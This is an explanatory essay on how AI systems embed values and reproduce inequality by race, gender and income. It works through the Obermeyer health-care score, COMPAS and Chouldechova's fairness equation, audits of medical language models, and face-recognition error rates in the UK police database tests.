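# How AI systems carry values and reproduce inequality by gender, race and geopolitical position

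## Values, bias, structural inequality and intersectionality explained

An AI system can treat people unequally even if nobody who built, bought or used it was prejudiced or meant it to. A bank may want a program that predicts who will repay a loan, or a company may train a chatbot on whatever text it can collect. In both cases, someone has to decide what the program will predict, which records or texts it will learn from, and which mistakes are tolerable. Research on AI and inequality is largely about these decisions and how their effects differ by gender, race and country.

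An *embedded value* is a preference about what matters that people build into a system's goals, data or rules, intentionally or not. *Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups. Such a difference is not always unfair. For example, a program that invites more women than men for breast scans treats the sexes differently without wronging anyone. Many writers include unfairness in the definition of bias, so two people can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether a system is biased.

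### Politics without a plan

The idea that technology can carry values is older than machine learning. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that this can happen in two ways. Some technologies seem to require a certain kind of political order. For example, a state with an atomic bomb needs a tight, centralised chain of command to control it. More often, a device's design settles a dispute within a community in favour of some people over others.

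Winner's best-known example is the overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, built them too low for buses to pass beneath. Winner, following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, interpreted this as a way to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the public beach at the end of the road. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the authorities already barred buses from the parkways, so Moses hardly needed low bridges to keep them out. This objection seriously weakens the bridges as evidence of a hidden purpose, but it weakens Winner's general thesis much less, because he did not rest that on deliberate plans alone. Engineers and architects had for generations designed buildings, buses and pavements that shut out disabled people, and Winner attributed this to long neglect.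 Neglect is also the more useful model for software, where evidence of a deliberate plan is rare.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum turned this line of thought to computers in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), and sorted bias by its origin.

Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the system. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of a program that encoded Britain's 1981 nationality law. Under that law, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman counted as the mother of all her children. The programmers translated the rule faithfully, so the program reproduced the distinction and would have kept applying it after a repeal until someone rewrote the code.

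Technical bias comes from the limits of a system's technology or method. For example, an airline reservation screen has room for only a few flights at a time, and travel agents tend to book from the first screen. Airlines whose flights appear on the second screen therefore lose business, whatever rule orders the list.

Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when its users or their circumstances change. The program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals was designed when few married couples looked for posts together, but such couples became more common as more women entered medicine. The program gave priority to the choices of the higher-rated partner, and the other partner often ended up at a hospital far down their list. The software had not changed, and a test before release would have found nothing wrong with it. The origin of a bias therefore matters for detecting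 it.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues drew a second distinction, based on how people are harmed. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds something people want or need, such as a job, a loan or a university place. In an early case, the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London marked down women and applicants with foreign-sounding names between 1982 and 1986. The program followed the pattern of past selections, and may have denied as many as 60 people a year the chance of a place.

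A harm of representation occurs when a system demeans a group, reduces it to a stereotype or leaves it out. In 2015 Google's photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the software from applying the label to anything, and the block was still in place in 2023. No one lost a job or a loan through the mislabelling, so a count of refusals would have missed it. Researchers have measured harms of allocation more often, partly because refusals are easier to count than insults, which have to be interpreted.

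One output can do both kinds of harm. Latanya Sweeney found in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) that searches for names given mostly to Black babies brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often than searches for names given mostly to white babies. Such an advertisement insults the person named, who may also lose an interview if an employer runs the search.

### Structural inequality

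*Structural inequality* is lasting disadvantage that institutions and the past distribution of resources produce, even if no individual is prejudiced. Prejudice lies in what a person believes or feels about a group. A rough way to distinguish them is to imagine replacing every decision-maker with a fair-minded one. Inequality caused by prejudice would stop, but structural inequality would continue because the new decision-makers would apply the same rules to people who start from unequal positions.

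Seniority rules show how this works. Many factories lay off the most recently hired workers first. If a factory refused to hire members of a group until ten years ago, those it has hired since have less seniority and will lose their jobs first in the next recession. This can happen even if the manager deciding on layoffs doesn't know anyone's race or sex. American law has long accepted this result. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, tells its investigators in a manual that a seniority system can carry the effects of past discrimination into the present without violating the law if it is "bona fide", which roughly means that nobody set it up or runs it in order to discriminate.

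So a disadvantage can be lawful even when it is real and traceable to earlier discrimination. The same can be true of a disadvantage produced by a computer program that learns from data shaped by such rules.

### Intersectionality and the General Motors case

The lawsuit that became the standard example of *intersectionality*, the thesis that categories such as race and sex combine to produce disadvantages that neither produces alone, challenged a seniority rule of this kind. The facts here come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 General Motors kept women off the assembly line at its St. Louis plant, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. The company cited state laws that limited women's working day and kept them away from moving machinery. Some women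 worked in the "cushion room", which produced seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, as a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off workers, starting with the most recent hires. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman in production lost her job, and the only Black woman left at the company was the janitor.

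Five of the women sued as Black women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work by race or sex. The district court ruled in 1976 that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". On the sex claim, the court reasoned that General Motors had hired women before the Act took effect, so its seniority system could not perpetuate a past exclusion of women. It thought the race claim viable but wanted it joined to another case against the company, and dismissed it when the judge in that case refused. General Motors had hired both women and Black workers, so considering sex and race separately hid its exclusion of Black women.

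In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) centred an argument about discrimination law as a whole, and about feminist and antiracist politics, on this ruling. She blamed a "single-axis framework", in which courts modelled sex discrimination on white women's experience and race discrimination on Black men's, and so protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She also argued that adding the two disadvantages together would not be enough, because the combined experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The St. Louis plant supports her argument, since white women could get jobs in the cushion room and Black men could get jobs elsewhere in the plant, but Black women, with one exception, could not get any.

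The district court based its refusal on a fear that new protected classes would multiply by "permutation and combination", and two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands do already make forty combinations. Crenshaw replied that courts applied this worry unevenly. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also relies on a combination, since neither white women nor Black men suffer the discrimination he complains of, and she knew of no case in which a court had rejected such a man's claim on that ground. Her reply shows that the courts were inconsistent, but it leaves open how far groups should be divided, which is still a problem for anyone who tests software.

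A second case in her article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, concerns statistical evidence. Between 1976 and 1979 white men held 70 to 77 per cent of the company's first-level supervisory posts, and Black women held 0 to 2.2 per cent. Moore, a Black woman passed over for promotion, wanted to represent all the women at the firm. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not represent white women adequately. That left her with figures for Black women alone. The court did consider them as a group, but the group was so small that promoting two of its members would have brought it up to its expected share, so the court was unwilling to infer discrimination from the gap.

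Other judges recognized combined claims. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, Randall (1980) heard the appeal of a woman who said her employer had denied her a promotion because of her race and sex. Randall accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. Crenshaw acknowledged such rulings, but thought that even these courts treated Black women's claims as a special case alongside a "standard" one.

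In the General Motors case, the Eighth Circuit did not entirely accept the lower court's reasoning for refusing to combine race and sex. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, citing two Supreme Court decisions issued after the parties submitted the appeal, and sent part of the case back. Considering race and sex together was necessary to understand what had happened at the plant, but it would not by itself have made the seniority system unlawful.

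In AI, intersectionality matters first of all for testing. A *single-axis test* compares groups on one category at a time, such as women with men. A program can pass separate tests for gender and race, for example, and still perform poorly for Black women. Statisticians have since developed formal measures for combined groups, and feminist and race-critical scholars have applied intersectionality to much more than error rates.

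### How developers build a scoring system and a language model

A scoring system predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The developer gathers past cases with known outcomes and runs a procedure that finds which combinations of facts best predicted them. This produces a formula that scores each new person. Often what matters is hard to record, so the developer uses a *proxy*, a measurable substitute, such as medical spending for medical need. Someone then sets a cut-off above which the system flags a person. Any cut-off will wrongly flag some people and miss others. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags. If 1,000 borrowers would have repaid and the system flags 150 of them as likely defaulters, the rate is 15 per cent. Raising the cut-off would reduce that number, but the system would miss more people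 who will default.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, begins with *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. In *post-training*, developers shape how it answers by showing it examples of good replies, adjusting it towards the answers that human raters preferred, and adding written rules about how it should behave.

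Values can enter at any of these points:

- What the system predicts. A hospital that ranks patients by expected spending has let money stand for need.
- Which records or texts it learns from. People who rarely saw a doctor, or whose language has little presence online, contribute little.
- Whose judgement it learns from. Somebody decided which past employees counted as successful, and somebody rates which of two answers is better.
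- The written rules, for example on what a chatbot should refuse or how it should describe a disputed border.
- The cut-off, which fixes how many people the system will wrongly flag in order to miss fewer of the others.
- The tests before release, including which groups the developer compares and whether it compares them in combination.
- Where and on whom an organisation uses the system, which may be far from anything its designers had in mind.
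- Who owns the computers and who does the low-paid labelling, since the owners make most of the other choices on this list.

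## Choosing what to predict: how a score inherits past inequality

Researchers have already settled what counts as a good system before anyone decides what a particular one will predict. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, and recorded a value whenever a sentence presented a property of the work as desirable. They looked for seven ethical principles and user rights from the start, and added other values as they found them.

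Performance appeared most often, in 96 per cent of papers, followed by generalisation (a method also working on new data or tasks) in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any social need the work might serve, and 98 did not mention possible harm.

The papers consistently measured performance as accuracy averaged over all cases. By that measure, a system can score 95 per cent while failing on every member of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the test data. Although performance sounds neutral, measuring it this way embeds the value that every case should count equally. Many people would defend that value, since the alternative requires someone to decide which groups should count for more.

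Pairs of readers coded 40 of the papers twice and agreed 87 per cent of the time, though their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate after allowing for chance. That matters little when the contrast is between 96 per cent and zero. A more serious limit is that the coding covers only what authors chose to tell reviewers in a few pages. Someone proving a theorem about optimisation may care a great deal about justice and have no reason to mention it. The sample also ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values concentrate power, for example because methods that need huge datasets favour whoever can afford them. That is an interpretation of the texts, which the counts alone do not establish, but the counts do show that the definitions of success in the field's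 most imitated papers left out who receives the wrong answers.

### A health-care score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run schemes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

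The scheme was meant for the patients with the greatest need for care. Insurance claims record costs but not need, so the developer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software used the previous year's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

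The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients' diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia were also worse.

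Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the spending gap. Poverty can still keep insured people from care if they have no transport or cannot leave work or children. Distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices may also contribute. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Software that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap, even if it adds no bias.

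To measure the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Choosing a better proxy had a smaller effect than these figures, although people often quote them as a measure of it. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The simulation probably showed a larger effect partly because it used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict in advance. The illness model was modestly worse at identifying patients with high costs. The patients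 it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those ranked highest by the cost model.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, keeping the data and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

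A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may miss illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor. The improved score could still underestimate need among people with poor access to care, although researchers can check this against laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

### Medical language models

A language model learns from text written within the same health system, so it may inherit that system's biases even though it isn't trained to predict spending. Researchers look for inherited bias with *paired audits*, which submit the same case several times and change only a detail that signals the patient's identity. Hiring audits use the same method when they change only the name on a job application.

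A large test of this kind, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), covered race, gender and income together. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients described as having high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes. The income result resembles the spending gap in the hospital data. In the other results the models recommended more care, but an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric referral is also a harm.

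Later tests have found smaller differences by race and sex, at least for some tasks. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models pain cases in which the patient was a man or a woman of one of four races. Some versions stated race and sex outright, and others gave only a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. All differences in rated pain were within one point on a ten-point scale.

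Their results for opioids are less reassuring, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were also small ones from 2025. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in from 6 to 93 per cent of answers. A hospital that picks a model is therefore making a large decision about pain treatment, whether or not it checks for bias.

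*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for dental X-rays. Several differences by race and sex were statistically clear but tiny. For example, describing the patient as a woman changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's prognosis by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

Young and Matthews did not vary income, but other studies suggest that it affects models' answers. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three models changed how urgently they told patients to seek care according to their socioeconomic status, even with identical symptoms. The paper calls the direction of the change protective and attributes the change to the models' assumptions about who has access to care. The models' explanations mostly did not mention the patient's status, and instructing the models to avoid bias did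 not remove the effect. Three Chinese models tested in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) also gave answers that varied with income, insurance, sex and ethnicity. One of them, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women.

These studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show that medical models in general have become fairer. They do suggest that testing only for differences by race and sex could miss a difference by income.

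### The COMPAS dispute

In the hospital case, a better proxy removed most of the measured bias. But no choice of formula can remove the problem at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

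Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, since about 60 per cent of those rated as higher risk in each group reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but they measured different things. ProPublica calculated how often the tool flagged people who did not go on to reoffend, which is what a defendant in that position would care about. Northpointe's figure was the share of flagged people who did reoffend, which a judge looking at a score would want to know.

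Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the answers diverge. Her equation links four quantities:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

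The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool catches all of them except the fraction FNR, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, and the wrong ones make up the remaining 1 − PPV. The number of wrong flags is therefore the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide the wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N. N cancels, which leaves:

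**FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)**

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and only 30 per cent of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
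| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged, only because the groups' reoffending rates differ. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable once a high score meant the same for both groups.

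Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 about *calibrated* scores, where a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, the groups' average calibrated scores cannot match both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

### What the equation leaves to judgement

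The equation shows that an imperfect tool cannot equalise PPV, FNR and FPR across groups with different base rates, so someone has to choose which to give up. One option is to keep PPV equal and also equalise FPR by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Another option is to use a different cut-off for each race, which she thought might be preferable in some cases. The chance of reoffending that a "high risk" label represents would then depend on the defendant's race, and two people with the same score could be treated differently.

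Better prediction would reduce the harm but not settle the dispute. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.8 and the FNR stayed at 0.3, the false positive rates would fall to 17.5 per cent in group A and 7.5 per cent in the other group. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but group A's rate would still be more than twice as high.

The effect of a wrong flag depends on what the court does with it. If a high score adds nine months to a sentence, people in group A of the original example who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.4 months more than their counterparts in group B (nine months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates). If a high score instead brings help with housing or addiction, as some tools are meant to do, a false positive may benefit the person. A high hospital score also brought help, and the injustice there was failing to flag people.

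The equation also doesn't show that COMPAS was fair apart from the effect of differing base rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as true. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data only show whom the authorities caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch the same proportion of reoffenders in each group, the records understate both base rates but keep their ratio. If police watch one group more closely,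 the records can show a difference that doesn't exist. For example, if half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 per cent.

The inputs can have the same fault. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that a person's number of previous offences may reflect past racial bias in policing, and that plea bargaining can distort it too. Arrest records are probably the least reliable measure of offending for crimes such as drug possession, which police mainly find by searching people. They should be more accurate for murder, where there is usually a body and an investigation. The base rates in Broward County may therefore reflect differences in offending, in policing or in both, and a test that uses the same records cannot separate them.

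### Are human decisions any fairer?

Without a score, courts and hospitals rely on judges and doctors, who also make mistakes and have prejudices, so a flawed score may still be fairer than they are. There is good evidence that simple statistical rules predict at least as well as experts in many fields. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

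*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known study of judges, and it examined bail decisions in New York City. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Comparing their decisions with an algorithm's is difficult because nobody knows what the defendants held in jail would have done if released. The study dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants, and the extra people whom lenient judges released showed how such defendants behave. In a simulation, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any more failures to appear. The study found that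 such gains were possible while also reducing the racial disparity in jailing.

The case for COMPAS itself is weaker. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to predict whether Broward County defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions that gave age, sex and criminal history but not race. The combined judgement of 20 people was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. The participants also wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27 per cent of the white ones. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement might therefore not make the courts less accurate, but it would not remove the racial gap that ProPublica objected to.

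Some evidence from medicine favours the algorithms. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could have corrected the biased score when they decided whom to enrol. The patients they chose were 19.2 per cent Black, against 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Ranking patients by predicted illness would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent. Young and Matthews also review evidence of human bias in pain care. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid. In another study, half of the white medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. None of these studies compared doctors and language models on the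 same patients, so they do not show which would treat people more equally.

An algorithm is also easier to examine and correct than a profession. Researchers can run millions of cases through it, and its maker can change the target for every user at once, as the health-care manufacturer was able to do. But errors are also more dangerous when they reach every user. A bad rule in a national system can harm far more people than one prejudiced official can, as it did to thousands of families in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

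A score can improve decisions only if people act on it. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions since 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Once she accounted for different trends across regions, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

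## Face recognition: error rates by race and sex

A face search, like a risk score, depends on a cut-off. When police search a database for the person in a photograph, someone has to decide how alike two faces must look before the software reports a match. If the cut-off is too low, the search will return innocent people, and may do so much more often for some groups than for others.

### How a face search works

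Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers. Developers train the software on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their lists. The *threshold* is the lowest score that counts as a match.

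Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as with the cut-off of a risk score, so testers run two kinds of search. In one, the person is in the database, and testers check whether the software finds that person. In the other, the person is absent, so any match is false. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for absent people that return a match.

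The same threshold can give two groups very different FPIRs. If developers train the software mostly on white faces, it may learn more features that tell white people apart than features that tell Black people apart. Two Black strangers will then tend to get a higher similarity score than two white strangers, so more pairs of Black strangers will pass the threshold.

The size of the database matters too, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If *f* is the chance that photographs of two different people pass the threshold, and the database holds *N* photographs, then roughly:

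**FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N**

If *f* is one in 10 million for group A and one in 2 million for group B, the FPIR with 180,000 photographs is about 2 per cent for A and 9 per cent for B. With 19 million photographs, it is about 85 per cent for A and almost 100 per cent for B. The ratio between the groups falls from about five to about 1.2, but only because almost every search of the larger database goes wrong. A statement that software makes five times as many errors for one group therefore means little without the threshold and the size of the database.

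### Gender Shades and the American tests

The best-known study of bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. It did not test identification. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone and sex. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

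The companies improved their products quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 per cent. Amazon's product, which they had added to the test, misclassified 31 per cent of these women. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and the *Gender Shades* figures do not directly measure how often a police search returns the wrong person.

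In 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, these rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women usually had higher rates than men. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter and that dark skin is not the whole explanation. The best algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives, so a large gap is not inevitable.

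More recent figures show that a system can be accurate overall and still have a large gap between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. As of March 2025, the best-performing system falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This compares two extremes, and such a ratio can be very large even when both rates are low.

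### The UK police database

British police use face search mainly to identify people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the country's measurement institute to test the search software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025.

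The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. Of these, 168 were white, 111 were Black, 98 were Asian and 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups.

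The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches. With no threshold, the software ranked it first in all but three. But a search without a threshold returns somebody even when the right person is absent, so the laboratory ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph removed. The table gives results at five thresholds. The second column is the percentage of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the columns after it are FPIRs, also in per cent.

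| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

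At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. From these figures, Black men and Black women would seem to face a similar problem. In fact the rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. The overall figure is simply the average for 51 men and 60 women:

**(51 × 0.4 + 60 × 9.9) ÷ 111 = 5.5**

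The overall rate for Black volunteers is more than ten times the true rate for the men and little more than half the true rate for the women. Testing by sex alone would also have missed the problem, since it gives 3.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. Adding a fixed penalty for being a woman to a fixed penalty for race does not account for the results either. Among Asian volunteers the men had the higher rate at this threshold, although that difference could be chance. Crenshaw's criticism of the courts, that looking at race and sex separately can hide what happens to Black women, applies here almost exactly.

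Black men do not keep their advantage at looser settings. At 0.7 their FPIR was 26.8 per cent, three times that of white men.

The size of these gaps is less certain than their existence. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true false positive rate at 0.8, measured at 9.9 per cent, could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. Press reports correctly said that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women at this setting. But the 82 white women were the subject of roughly 800 searches, so their rate of 0.1 per cent probably represents a single false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.7 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 to 57 percentage points.

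### Who ends up on the list

A false match endangers the person the software wrongly returns, not the person in the searched photograph. The two are usually of the same race and sex, and the person returned is usually someone police have detained before. The mix of people police search for therefore also affects who is wrongly returned.

The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. White men accounted for 69 per cent of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 29 per cent of the people wrongly returned as the best match. Asian men accounted for 7 per cent of arrests but would be 27 per cent of the people wrongly returned, and Black women accounted for 1 per cent of arrests but would be 9 per cent. Most of the people wrongly returned would still be men, because police arrest far more men than women.

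These estimates use the test's evenly balanced database, and the police database is probably very different. If it resembles the arrest figures, a search compares a Black woman's photograph with those of relatively few other Black women, and a white man's with those of millions of other white men, which could make the gap narrower in real searches than in the test. The police database is also about 100 times as large, so false matches at any given threshold should be more common. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, unlike much CCTV. The test is good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but it doesn't measure the error rates of actual police searches.

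### A stricter threshold, briefly

Judging by the table, the 0.9 setting seems an easy remedy. It produced no false positives for anyone, and the software still found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database. It found a smaller share of Black people (87 per cent) than of white (91 per cent) or Asian people (98 per cent). But for most people in the database, being wrongly named as a possible suspect is surely worse than not being found.

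Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for a match. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

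The forces may have been partly right. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches too, so the stricter setting probably made them miss more real suspects than the laboratory's clean photographs would suggest. But a lead is useful only if it points to the right person, and the fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many of the lost matches were real suspects and how many were innocent people. To find out, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of those matches.

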